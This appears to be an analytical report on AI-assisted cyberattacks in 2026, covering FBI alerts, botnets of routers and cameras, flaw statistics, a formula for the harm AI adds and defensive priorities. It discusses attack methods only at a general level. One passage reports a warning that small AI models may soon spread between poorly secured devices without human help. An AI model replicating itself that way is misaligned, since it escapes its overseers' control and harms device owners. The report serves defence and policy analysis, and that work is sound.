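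A November FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), described similar attacks using a single free hacking tool. The tool appeared in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August. Its developer withdrew it in October, but copies stayed in circulation. Attackers had used it against banks, hospitals, manufacturers, energy companies and governments, mostly with cheap Chinese AI models. In some intrusions, they gained high-level access less than three hours after first targeting the victim.

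By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours. If attackers with cheaper models needed less than three hours in real organisations, those organisations probably had much weaker defences.

According to the alert, the tool was especially good at finding neglected systems on the edges of an organisation, such as supplier portals, employee apps and legacy services. Old software is therefore one item on the FBI's list of concerns, but the list is mostly web services and business applications, and it doesn't include home routers or cameras.

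On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) widened the warning from one tool to AI-run attacks in general. It said attackers had been using AI since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. These attacks generally combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain control. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reported that CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks on American public bodies and infrastructure organisations. The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, and people still chose the targets, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out.

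### Large organisations and newer flaws

A few victims may have been better defended. On 22 October 2026, the European Commission detected an attack that reportedly disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. A spokesperson called it an "AI-generated cybercampaign" by an unknown attacker, according to *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026).

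Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, adds that, according to Politico, the EU's own computer emergency team identified the tool. It was the same tool the FBI had warned about. Investigators found no evidence of a broad theft of staff data and knew of no ransom demand. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so it may have caused some of the disruption itself.

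Neither report explains how the attackers got in, so the case is hard to use as evidence for either side. The Commission has far more money and expertise than most victims. But it had already disclosed two other security incidents in 2026, and an organisation of its size has many places where somebody can make a mistake.

The same uncertainty applies to other prominent victims. The FBI's November alert mentions attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Financial firms usually spend heavily on security, but it isn't clear from the size of the theft whether the attackers beat strong defences or found a forgotten website. In another case, attackers went through a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts, though this figure counts attempts rather than successful break-ins.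 Even a company with excellent defences can be exposed through a supplier in this way.

American officials increasingly suspect that hackers linked to China used the same AI tool in recent attacks on US government systems, according to a New York Times report cited in InternetUA's *ФБР* (2026). Beijing denies it. If the officials are right, a government with the means to develop its own methods has chosen a free tool. That would show that such tools are useful even to skilled attackers, but we would still need to know how well defended the systems were.

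The security company Darktrace found a piece of apparently AI-written malware in attacks that used React2Shell, a newly published flaw in web software. Attackers were exploiting the flaw on a large scale within days of its publication, and they broke into one vulnerable cloud system less than two minutes after it went online. These attacks threatened current products whose owners had not yet installed a fix. One apparently AI-written program doesn't show that AI made the attacks this fast, because attackers have long used ordinary software to scan for newly published flaws.

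None of these cases shows an attacker using AI to find a zero-day in a hardened product, but attackers may still be able to do it. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details, as Martin reported in September. Some of Anthropic's models could by then find flaws in every major browser. An attacker has no reason to use up a valuable zero-day on a victim with a weak password, so a long list of easy break-ins is weak evidence about the hardest ones attackers could manage.

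The choice of model also affects which targets attackers can break into. Attackers have mostly used cheap models, and even Kimi K3 failed on the Chrome flaws. The mix of victims could change when open models get better at such tasks.

### Home routers and cameras

Nobody has publicly documented a campaign in which AI clearly helped attackers take over home routers or cameras. The closest case is TuxBot v3, a botnet program for connected devices that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks described in 2026. They concluded that a language model had written much of the code, partly because the program's author had forgotten to delete the model's safety disclaimer, according to SC Media's *New TuxBot v3 Evolution IoT botnet framework shows signs of AI development*.

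TuxBot's intended targets are much closer to legacy devices than Amazon's firewalls were. Aviatrix, another security company, says it uses known flaws and guessed passwords against many kinds of connected device. But Security Affairs' *TuxBot v3* quotes researchers who found that several functions didn't work, including the one meant to exploit flaws. Somebody had spent a year on the program, and AI had introduced most of the mistakes.

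It is unclear whether TuxBot has infected anything. OECD's *AI-Assisted TuxBot v3 IoT Botnet Actively Exploits Devices for DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that it is operational and has hijacked devices, but an AI system wrote that summary. The password-guessing part could have worked without the exploits, so some infections are plausible. The researchers' account of the broken code is still the better evidence, and it gives no reason to think AI made the botnet more dangerous than its predecessors.

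The people behind TuxBot probably didn't need AI to hijack such devices. Shared infrastructure links them to a group known for running several botnets of connected devices at once. This supports the view that old devices were already so easy to take over that AI adds little. But the researchers found that the broken features could be repaired, and fixed some with a language model's help. A more careful author, or a better model, might have produced a working program in much less than a year.

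AI has helped build at least one other botnet. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in July, in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet*, that a hacker did this with an AI agent from Google. Botnets can consist of office computers or rented servers instead of routers, so this case alone doesn't show that AI is being used against embedded devices.

Anthropic expects more serious attacks on connected devices, though so far this is a forecast. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company's researchers found that cheap TV boxes can run capable AI models, and that they warned in October that small models may soon be able to spread from one poorly secured device to another without human help. An ordinary botnet program carries a fixed set of exploits and passwords. If an AI model could work out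 a new way into each device it reached, rare devices would lose more of their protection, and the attacker would not have to pay for the computing power.

The NCSC thinks that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology "at scale" across critical national infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly. The agency dealt with 200 incidents affecting British infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, but that total includes attacks made without AI, so it isn't evidence that the predicted trend has begun.

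### What investigators are likely to miss

The shortage of router and camera cases may partly reflect who investigates attacks and what they look for. In each of the main cases, a specific piece of evidence revealed that the attackers had used AI.

| Target | Way in | What pointed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls | Weak passwords on exposed pages | Files the attacker left on an open server |
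| Argentine healthcare organisation | Flaw in a web application | The attacker's instructions to the model |
| European Commission | Not disclosed | A known AI tool, reportedly recognised by the EU's emergency team |
| Organisations covered by the FBI's December warning | Often several configuration mistakes | Unusual speed, and traces of known tools |
| Systems with the React2Shell flaw | Newly published flaw | The style of the malware |
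| Connected devices (TuxBot) | Known flaws and weak passwords, as planned | A safety disclaimer left in the code |

Many of these clues come from careless attackers or noisy software. Someone who uses AI privately to find a flaw, then writes a clean exploit and uses it once, may leave nothing on the victim's network to show that AI was involved. So the record probably leaves out some of the most skilled attackers, who are the most likely to attack hardened targets. It could soon leave out more of the less skilled ones too, since the NCSC warns that future tools may be quieter.

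Attacks on home devices are also easy to miss because people seldom investigate or report them. A company that loses data will often hire investigators and may have a legal duty to inform the people affected. The Commission, for instance, notified those people and stayed in touch with the EU's data protection authority. The FBI's description of AI attacks draws on its investigations and on reports from victims, but the owner of a hijacked camera seldom notices anything to report. Few people would pay a specialist to examine a cheap camera even if they suspected something.

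Suppose, for example, that AI helps with 100 break-ins at companies and 100 campaigns against home devices, and investigators discover its role in 20 of the break-ins but only one of the home-device campaigns. The record would then show 20 times as many AI-assisted attacks on companies as on home devices, although the true numbers are equal.

Honeypots make up for some of the missing reports, because researchers can watch attacks arrive without waiting for an owner to notice. Help Net Security's *New Mirai variants target routers and DVRs in parallel campaigns* describes a 2026 botnet that Akamai found this way, which spreads through a known flaw in D-Link routers and shows no sign of AI. But a honeypot records only the attack, and an exploit written by a model can look the same as one written by a person, so researchers may well have seen AI-assisted attacks on routers without recognising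 them.

Errors can also exaggerate AI's role. The Commission's phrase "AI-generated" could describe anything from an attack run almost entirely by agents to one in which a person used a chatbot to write a script. Security companies that sell protection against AI attacks have a commercial interest in finding them. Officials blamed technical faults for most of a series of US outages in November, according to Skinner. Johnson notes that the rush to patch flaws found by AI seems to have caused some of the trouble.

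Counts of the hacking tool's control panels don't show how many victims it was used against. The FBI's November alert mentions more than 1,600 panels visible on the internet, while ThreatRoundup relays a later count of 8,427, covering June to late November. Nine-tenths of the 8,427 first appeared after the developer had withdrawn the tool, so the withdrawal didn't stop it from spreading. But some of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers, and a criminal may have used a panel against one victim, hundreds or none.

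## What each kind of break-in is worth, and how to compare them

Even an exact count of break-ins would not measure how much harm they did, because a hijacked camera and a stolen customer database would each count once. A fair comparison also requires knowing how much damage each kind of break-in usually causes and how much of that damage AI added.

### Flooding attacks from Mirai to Aisuru

Hijacked devices are best known for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices send traffic to one website or network until it can't respond to real visitors. The Mirai malware made these attacks notorious in 2016. It got into cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a short list of factory passwords, and that October attackers used it against Dyn, a company that browsers relied on to find Twitter, Netflix and many other sites. Mirai's source code was already public by then,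 and criminals still adapt it.

Later botnets are much larger. Cloudflare (2025), which protects websites from botnet attacks, estimated that the Aisuru botnet had one to four million devices. In November 2025, Aisuru launched an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, nearly six times the largest of 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks*.

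In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against the Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts their combined size at more than three million devices, mostly products such as video recorders, webcams and routers. The operators sold access to other criminals. Some victims received extortion demands, and some reported losses of tens of thousands of dollars.

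We can roughly estimate the harm per device from these figures. The four botnets issued at least 316,000 attack commands. If each command had cost somebody $20,000, the total would be about $6.3 billion, or $2,100 for each of the three million devices. That is surely far too high, since most floods are small and brief. Of the network floods Cloudflare blocked in the first half of 2026, 91% ended within ten minutes (Cloudflare, 2026). If only one command in 100 did $20,000 of damage and the rest did none (an invented rate), the harm would be about $21 per device.

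It's hard to tell how much the police action achieved. Cloudflare blocked 130 floods of more than one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Cloudflare (2026) suggests in its third-quarter report that the action against the four botnets may explain the latest fall, but the authorities acted in March, before the second-quarter rise. New botnets have also appeared. Antipov (2026) reported in *4 Тбит/с через домашний Wi-Fi* that researchers had found about 296,000 routers, cameras and other devices in one called Dysphoria.

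Attackers can also flood a victim without hijacking devices, by tricking badly configured public servers into sending it large replies. Cloudflare saw a shift towards this method in the first half of 2026. Removing every old router from the internet would therefore reduce flooding attacks but not end them.

### Renting out a household's connection

A hijacked device also has a home internet address, which websites tend to trust more than the address of a rented server. Companies called residential proxy services sell access to these addresses. Their customers include people who break into online accounts, fake clicks on ads or copy websites in bulk.

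The largest recent case had little to do with old flaws. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes that Google and its partners took down in November. Google concluded that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had installed the malicious software and sold access to criminals. Buyers could have installed every update and still had a hijacked device.

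Proxy services can also expose other equipment in the home. The KimWolf botnet infected millions of TV boxes very quickly through a weakness in these services that let it reach devices behind people's routers. Dozens of services fixed the weakness after the startup Synthient published its research in January 2026, and KimWolf then broke up into smaller botnets. In this case, a few dozen companies could protect millions of devices without the owners doing anything.

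Most of the harm falls on the people whose accounts the proxy's customers break into, and nobody has published a total for it.

### Spying on traffic and hiding state attacks

A router carries all of a household's internet traffic, so whoever controls it can watch or redirect some of that traffic. Forest Blizzard, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, has done this since at least August 2025. It changed a setting on home and small-office routers so that their users' computers relied on Russian-controlled servers to find each website. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking* (2026) identified more than 200 organisations and 5,000 consumer devices affected by the campaign.

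The campaign included more than 18,000 routers at its peak in December 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Most were past end of life or far behind on updates, and the group broke in through known flaws. It mainly targeted government bodies such as foreign ministries and police forces.

For most victims, who numbered in the thousands of households, the group only learned which websites they looked up. In a few cases, it sent people to a fake copy of a Microsoft email service or a government server, and could read what they sent if they ignored their browser's warning. It may have read the email of a few officials this way. Microsoft points out that a home router can expose an employer's data even when the employer's systems are secure.

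Chinese state hackers mostly use such devices to hide where their attacks come from. NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), which agencies from nine other countries co-signed, explains that an attacker's traffic passes through several hijacked devices and usually leaves from one in the target's region. To the target, the traffic looks like a local broadband customer's. The NCSC believes that most hackers connected to China now work this way, and that several groups may share one network.

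These networks range widely in size. Raptor Train, which a Chinese company managed, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. In *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers*, Constantin (2026) reported that the JDY botnet scans the internet for flaws within hours of their disclosure. JDY has links to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that has gained access to critical infrastructure to be able to disrupt it later.

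In August 2026 American authorities disrupted another such network, belonging to a group called QTFY (Ahmed, 2026, *US Disrupts Global Botnet Used by China-Linked QTFY Hackers*). According to Lawfare, the group's customers included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The FBI alleges that those customers targeted the US Senate, hospitals, telecoms companies and banks.

| Network | Devices | Main use |
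|---|---:|---|
| Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad | More than 3 million | Flooding |
| XCPE | More than 1.3 million | Proxies and advertising fraud |
| Dysphoria | About 296,000 | Flooding and proxies |
| Raptor Train | More than 200,000 | Hiding state espionage |
| Forest Blizzard's routers | More than 18,000 | Redirecting traffic |
| JDY | 1,500 | Scouting for targets |

The number of devices in a botnet is a poor guide to the harm it does. JDY is about 2,000 times smaller than the four flooding botnets, but if it helps a state shut down a power grid, it will do far more damage than they did.

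### Which flaws attackers use

VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) sorts 181 flaws in edge devices, including home routers, by the support status of the affected product. The company added these flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) in 2025.

| Support status | All 181 flaws | 35 flaws used by botnets | 43 flaws also in CISA's catalogue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
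| End of life | 33.7% | 16 | 27.9% |
| Probably end of life | 8.8% | 5 | None |
| No longer sold | 4.4% | 4 | 4.6% |
| Supported | 53% | 10 | 67.4% |

42.5% of the flaws were in products at or probably past end of life, but more than half were in products that still had support. The end-of-life share was higher among flaws used by botnets. VulnCheck's text puts it at 65%, but its chart shows 21 of 35, or 60%. For the other 146 flaws, the share works out to about 38%.

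Seven of the 181 flaws had a known connection to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. All seven were in business products from Fortinet, SonicWall, Ivanti and Citrix, and VulnCheck linked none of them to a botnet. Seven cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that criminals who want a large payment from one victim target different equipment from criminals who want many cheap devices.

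Only 43 of the flaws (23.7%) were also in CISA's catalogue, including just five of the 35 that botnets used. VulnCheck says this is because CISA normally lists a flaw only if a fix or other remedy exists, many of the products are sold mainly outside the United States, and federal agencies seldom use home routers. People who rely on CISA's catalogue alone will therefore underestimate how often attackers exploit old consumer equipment.

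VulnCheck's percentages count flaws, so a flaw that attackers used once counts as much as one they used on a million routers. A single brand, Totolink, had 21 of the 181 flaws. VulnCheck also had to guess the status of many products. It treated a product as probably past end of life after two years without an update and as end of life after five, so it may have misjudged some products whose makers are slow to release updates. No one knows what share of all edge devices in use are unsupported, so we can't tell from the 42.5% figure whether an unsupported device is more likely to be attacked than a supported one.

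Cisco (2026) gives a similar share for end-of-life devices, nearly 40%, but this doesn't confirm VulnCheck's figure, because Cisco ranked flaws in all kinds of software by how often attackers tried to exploit them. Only 23% of its top 100 directly affected network devices, according to Help Net Security's *32% of top-exploited vulnerabilities are over a decade old*. Some of the others were in shared software components, which both old and current products may contain.

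Both companies benefit from these findings. VulnCheck sells data about exploited flaws and urges readers of its report to look beyond CISA's free catalogue. In Cisco Talos' *Inside the Talos 2025 Year in Review*, one speaker cites the 40% figure and the next soon discusses the protections built into Cisco's products.

But Cisco also published a finding that is less helpful to its sales. Cisco Talos' *Year in Review vulnerabilities old and new and something React2* found that attackers now choose flaws less by age than by whether they can reach and exploit them, and how close the flaws get them to the systems that control logins. Both old and new devices are therefore valuable to attackers in the right place.

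### A formula for the harm that AI adds

A simple formula puts the number of targets, the effect of AI and the cost of each break-in together:

added harm = N × (q1 − q0) × h

N is the number of targets of one kind. q0 is the yearly chance of a break-in at any given target without AI, and q1 is the chance with AI. h is the average harm from a break-in. The formula leaves out the harm that would have happened without AI.

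All the figures in this example are invented, although one million old devices is close to the low estimate for three brands.

| Kind of target | N | q0 | q1 | h | Added harm per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old devices | 1,000,000 | 10% | 15% | $50 | $2.5 million |
| Neglected firms | 200,000 | 2% | 6% | $100,000 | $800 million |
| Hardened networks | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | $2 million | $200 million |

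AI causes 50,000 extra break-ins among the old devices, 8,000 among the neglected firms and 100 among the hardened networks. The old devices account for 86% of the extra break-ins but only 0.25% of the added harm. The yearly risk to the hardened networks rises elevenfold, by far the largest proportional change.

The $50 covers only the device owner's loss. If each hijacked device also enables $5,000 of harm to other people, that adds $250 million, and the total for old devices exceeds the total for hardened networks. To match the total for neglected firms, each old device would need to cause about $16,000 of harm.

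Flooding attacks alone probably don't justify a figure of $5,000 per device. At that rate, the three million devices in the four big botnets would have caused $15 billion of harm, or more than $47,000 for every recorded attack command. The figure is plausible only if fraud through proxies is very costly, or if attackers use some of the devices for something as serious as an attack on a power grid.

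The harm to others is also easy to count twice. If a criminal uses a hijacked router to hide a break-in at a firm, the loss should go in the router's row or the firm's row, but not both. The router's row should also include only harm that wouldn't have happened without that router. JDY needs about 1,500 routers, and its operators have a very large number of vulnerable ones to choose from. If one more router becomes easy to hijack, JDY's victims are probably no worse off. So the average harm per hijacked device can be high while the harm from an additional one is close to zero.

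### Patchable and unpatchable systems

People who worry most about unpatchable devices can argue that a single year is too short. Schneier and Raghavan's essay in Schneier on Security supports this. They divide systems by whether their owners can patch them and by how easily someone can confirm a suspected flaw. Standard web applications in the cloud do well on both counts. Household appliances and industrial equipment have flaws that are easy to find and fairly easy to confirm, but hard or impossible to patch. In large systems made of thousands of connected services, real flaws can be hard to tell from false alarms.

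In the formula, q1 should therefore fall again for systems that people can patch, as defenders use AI to find and fix flaws, but stay high for the rest. Schneier and Raghavan expect perhaps "a few years of constant hacks" before it falls.

Suppose the extra risk to neglected firms lasts two years and the extra risk to old devices lasts ten. The total harm is $1.6 billion for the firms. For the old devices, it is only $25 million if we count just their owners' losses, but about $2.5 billion if each hacked device also does $5,000 of harm to others. So the longer duration can move old devices ahead of neglected firms, but only if the harm to others is also large.

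Old devices also wear out. If a tenth of them disappear each year, their ten-year total falls to about $1.6 billion, the same as the firms' total. However, Wang and colleagues tracked retired devices for almost a year and saw no steady decline in their number. Newly retired models also keep joining them.

A more serious problem for this view is that patchable systems often go unpatched. More than half of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's study were in supported products. Smith (2026) reported in *Finite State's Larry Pesce* that attackers began hijacking MikroTik routers in September 2026, a day before the company released a fix. The attackers got in first even though Poland's computer emergency team had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI models. A patch also would not have protected the FortiGate owners who had weak passwords.

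Neglected firms therefore don't fit neatly into Schneier and Raghavan's division. Their systems can be patched, but if nobody installs the patches, the extra risk could last as long as it does for an old router. If it lasted ten years instead of two, the firms' total would be $8 billion. The division is more useful for choosing a remedy than for predicting where the harm will be.

### How much a hardened network's risk can rise

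The best evidence about ability supports the view that AI mainly changes the danger to well-defended systems. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. But q1, the chance that a real attacker succeeds against a given network in a given year, also depends on whether anyone tries, gets a first connection and avoids detection.

Suppose an attacker has a model that nearly always succeeds in lab tests. Each year the attacker targets one in 20 hardened networks, connects to half of those, and completes 40% of the attacks before anyone notices. The chance of a successful attack on any one hardened network that year is then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1%.

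If attackers instead tried half of all hardened networks every year, the same calculation would give 10%. The added harm would be about $2 billion, more than twice the figure for the neglected firms. The number of attackers who have such a model could matter more than any further improvement in the model. More attackers would have one if open models catch up during 2027, as the NCSC expects.

The figure for h could also be too low. Some hardened networks belong to companies that supply software or hold login details for thousands of others, and a break-in at one of them can spread to its customers. An average of $2 million might be reasonable for an ordinary bank or laboratory but far too low for a major software supplier.

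Against this view, no publicly known attack clearly shows AI beating strong defences outside a test. If attackers choose targets by profit, the risk to hardened networks may not rise much until poorly defended firms improve their security or have nothing left worth stealing.

### Why neglected firms come out ahead in the example

Neglected firms have the highest total in the table because there are many of them and each has a fair amount to lose. That fits the known attacks of 2026, which mostly hit organisations with poor basic security.

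The result depends heavily on the $100,000 average. If the average were $10,000, the firms would add only $80 million and the hardened networks would be ahead. An average can also mislead when a few cases are very expensive. If 95 break-ins out of 100 cost $5,000 each and the other five cost $2 million each, the average is about $105,000, though nearly all victims lose far less.

Strictly, h should be the average harm from the extra break-ins that AI causes, which may do less harm than the usual ones. The FortiGate attacker, for example, often failed to get much further than the firewall. If AI mainly lets unskilled people start attacks that they can't finish, it could triple the number of break-ins while increasing the total harm by much less. If it also helps them finish, as Zero Energy suggests the best models could, the $100,000 figure may be too low.

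The categories of neglected firms and old devices also overlap. In July 2026, security agencies warned about Russian attacks through infrastructure firms' routers and urged organisations to replace outdated equipment (Vargas, 2026, *Russian hackers keep finding their way into critical networks through neglected routers*). Such a router is an old device, and the organisation using it is a neglected firm. The harm belongs in the firm's row because the firm suffers it, but replacing the router might have prevented it.

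### Whether AI adds anything for old devices

If old devices were already so easy to hijack that AI makes no difference, q1 equals q0 and their added harm is zero, no matter how many there are or how much harm each one does. XCPE is an extreme case because its 1.3 million TV boxes already had malicious software when their owners first switched them on, so AI could not have made them easier to hijack.

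Attackers could still take over more of the other old devices. G DATA's *Dusty, Deprecated & Abused* (2026) describes AryStinger, a botnet that attacks routers and storage devices that no longer get updates. Although some of the flaws it uses have been public for a decade or more, it had only 4,300 confirmed infections. Other botnets may have infected many similar devices, but it seems unlikely that attackers control nearly all of the vulnerable ones.

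Whether cheaper analysis raises q1 depends on why they don't. Rare models may cost too much to study, in which case cheaper analysis lowers the break-even number and q1 rises. Or attackers may already have all the devices they can use, in which case q1 hardly changes.

There is some evidence for both explanations. After British authorities exposed its methods in August 2025, Forest Blizzard went from a small set of routers to a much larger one. It began to "target everything that was vulnerable", according to a researcher quoted by Krebs on Security. A group that breaks into every router it can would probably break into more if AI gave it more working exploits.

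Criminals who sell flooding attacks may not need more devices. In the third quarter of 2026, 98% of the network floods that Cloudflare blocked were below one gigabit per second. Dividing the traffic in Aisuru's record attack by the botnet's estimated number of devices gives 8 to 31 megabits per second for each device, if all of them took part. At 10 megabits per second each, 100 devices could produce one gigabit per second, so a seller with 300,000 devices has plenty for customers who want attacks of that size.

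So AI could be quite helpful to spies who target particular households or organisations, but very little help to criminals who will take any device. Larry Pesce of the security company Finite State says in Smith's article that attackers who hijack routers in bulk usually want a broad, disposable base of devices rather than any one router. Such attackers have no special need for the rare models that AI would let them hack.

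AI could still lower the price of hijacked devices by helping more sellers obtain them. Cheaper flood attacks and proxies might then attract new customers, which could increase the total harm even if existing customers already had enough devices. Nobody has published prices that would show whether this is happening.

### Break-ins that happen together

The formula assumes that each break-in does the same harm however many others there are, which isn't true of flooding attacks. According to Cloudflare, 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a website, 100 gigabits can knock most unprotected data centres offline, and more than a terabit strains major internet infrastructure. If each device sends 10 megabits per second, those levels take 10, 10,000 and 100,000 devices. A botnet that grows from 10,000 devices to 100,000 can therefore disrupt targets that the smaller botnet could not.

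Break-ins at firms can also make one another worse. The 8,000 extra break-ins in the example could be spread over the year at about 22 a day, but if the firms all use the same faulty product, most could happen in one week. There would then be too few specialists to help everyone, and firms whose suppliers were also down would take longer to recover.

Shared software makes such a week more likely, and AI could raise the risk further by shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it on a large scale.

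### Rare catastrophes

An average over ordinary years can miss an event that has never happened. Volt Typhoon has used hijacked routers to establish itself inside critical infrastructure. Its network, the KV Botnet, was mostly Cisco and Netgear routers past end of life. In March 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission warned that attackers could use poorly secured routers to disrupt American infrastructure "immediately and severely". It was defending its decision to stop certifying new foreign-made home routers, but that decision did not address old routers already in use.

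Suppose, with invented figures again, that a successful attack on a country's power and water would cost $100 billion, and that AI raises the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. The added harm is $100 million a year, half the figure for the hardened networks. If AI raises the chance by 1 percentage point instead, the added harm is $1 billion a year, more than for any class in the table. Nobody can tell from past attacks which increase is right, so the ranking could depend on a number that can't be measured.

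It is also unclear how much of an attack's harm to attribute to each kind of target. In a single attack, an old router may hide the attacker, a neglected supplier may let the attacker in, and a hardened control centre may be the last barrier before the power supply. If the attack needed all three break-ins, each is in one sense responsible for all of the harm, and adding up their shares would count that harm three times.

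### Industrial and medical devices

$50 is a reasonable figure for a home camera, but not for every old device. Suppose 100,000 industrial controllers are exposed to the internet, roughly in line with scans from 2024 and 2025. If AI raises each controller's yearly chance of a break-in by one percentage point and the average harm is $100,000, the added harm is $100 million a year. That is 40 times the added harm from the million old devices in the table, even though there are a tenth as many controllers and their risk rises much less.

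The average harm could be much higher or lower than $100,000. One exposed controller might run a greenhouse pump while another of the same model, with the same firmware, runs a town's water supply. Only some controllers have a manual backup. An attacker who gets into a controller may also need to understand the particular plant to do serious damage. AI might help with that too, as Mythos Preview's success on the simulated industrial system Cooling Tower suggests.

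Break-ins to medical equipment are also hard to value because the worst harm is to patients. Google found the XCPE malware in karaoke machines and in healthcare devices that connect patients with doctors remotely. The same program on the same kind of hardware could slow one owner's internet and interrupt another's medical care. To include both in the formula, somebody has to put a price on harm to a patient, and that choice could affect the ranking more than any measurement of how well AI can hack.

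## What to defend first

A new router keeps out attackers whether or not they use AI, so we should decide what to defend first by comparing all the harm each measure prevents with its cost. The choice also depends on who can act. A company can unplug its own old firewall, but normally only the maker can write new firmware for a camera, and often only an internet provider can tell which household owns a hijacked camera.

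### Why faster patching doesn't help a device with no patch

A known flaw stays open until the maker publishes a fix and the owner installs it. If the maker takes 10 days and the owner takes another 30, attackers have 40 days. An owner who installs every fix on the day it appears reduces that to about 10. With a forever-day, the maker never publishes a fix, so the owner's speed makes no difference.

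In May 2026, Britain's NCSC also told organisations to replace unsupported technology or bring it back into support, especially where it faces the internet, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. Some suppliers of business equipment sell extended support, but the owner of a cheap home router can rarely buy it.

Cisco reached a similar conclusion after working with Mythos Preview. Its *Shields up* warns that when AI finds flaws in unsupported products, their owners will have "no good remediation options". The company recommends replacing everything that nobody can patch, but it has a financial interest in this advice because it sells replacements.

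Fast patching still matters for supported equipment, and owners can focus on a small share of flaws. More than 40,000 flaws received a CVE number in 2025, while CISA's catalogue gained about 400 newly exploited flaws, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. Only about 40 of the 400 were zero-days when attackers first used them. In June 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to prioritise patches by risk (*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, 2026). The catalogue is a poor guide to retired devices, though, because CISA normally leaves out flaws that have no remedy.

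### What organisations can do themselves

After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC gave organisations three priorities, which KBY Technologies lists in order.

1. **The internet-facing edge.** Organisations should disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online. They should know what remains exposed, patch it "within hours (rather than days)", watch it for signs of a break-in and be able to isolate it.
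2. **Legacy systems.** If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, its owner should plan to replace it or take it offline. Until then, the owner should assume that attackers may already be inside.
3. **Everything else.** Organisations should use passkeys or two-factor authentication, keep tested backups, rehearse their response to an attack and remove unsupported software.

Disconnecting devices from the internet is a sensible first priority. It mainly takes staff time, and it blocks direct attacks from the internet whether the attacker has a stolen password, an old exploit or a new zero-day. In the 661 break-ins Sophos investigated for its 2026 report, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 16% of cases and by guessing passwords in 15.6%. Taking a login page off the internet protects against both, while a patch only fixes the flaw. Disconnection can also be quick, as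 American water utilities showed when they took more than 97% of their exposed control screens offline.

Some old equipment has to stay reachable, such as a pump that a water company may need to control from 50 kilometres away. In their essay in Schneier on Security, Schneier and Raghavan recommend putting such equipment behind a restrictive firewall that its owner constantly updates. The updates are essential because attackers often target edge devices, including firewalls. If a company puts 20 unpatchable controllers behind one gateway that can be patched, it benefits only if it keeps patching the gateway. A firewall at the edge also does little against an intruder who is already inside the network, for instance through an employee's laptop.

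Other governments give similar advice. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* recommends reducing exposure to the internet, especially for administrators' login pages, legacy systems and industrial equipment. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* also begins with exposure, then covers faster patching and legacy systems. These agencies often draw on one another's work, so their agreement isn't strong independent evidence.

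### The American order to remove old edge devices

On 5 February 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-02, a directive that requires civilian federal agencies to replace edge devices their makers no longer support. These include load balancers, which spread traffic across several servers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* explains the steps, whose deadlines count from the date of issue.

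| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update to a supported version if there is one, unless this would disrupt a critical function |
| 5 May 2026 | Report which devices on CISA's list they have |
| 5 February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended, and add all other edge devices that are unsupported or will be within a year to the inventory |
| 5 August 2027 | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
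| 5 February 2028 | Have a permanent process for finding devices and removing them before support ends |

The last step may matter most in the long run, because more devices lose support every year. An agency that removed its old equipment once and then stopped checking would soon have unsupported devices again.

The directive has large gaps. It exempts industrial control equipment, where a break-in can do far more harm than on a typical router, and services that agencies buy through FedRAMP, the government's marketplace for approved cloud services. CISA also doesn't publish its list of devices, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*, so a town or a small company can't use it to check its own equipment.

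Agencies have to pay most of the cost. CISA monitors whether they comply (HSToday, *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Strengthen Edge Device Security*), but there are no public figures for how many devices agencies have reported or removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the first deadlines worked.

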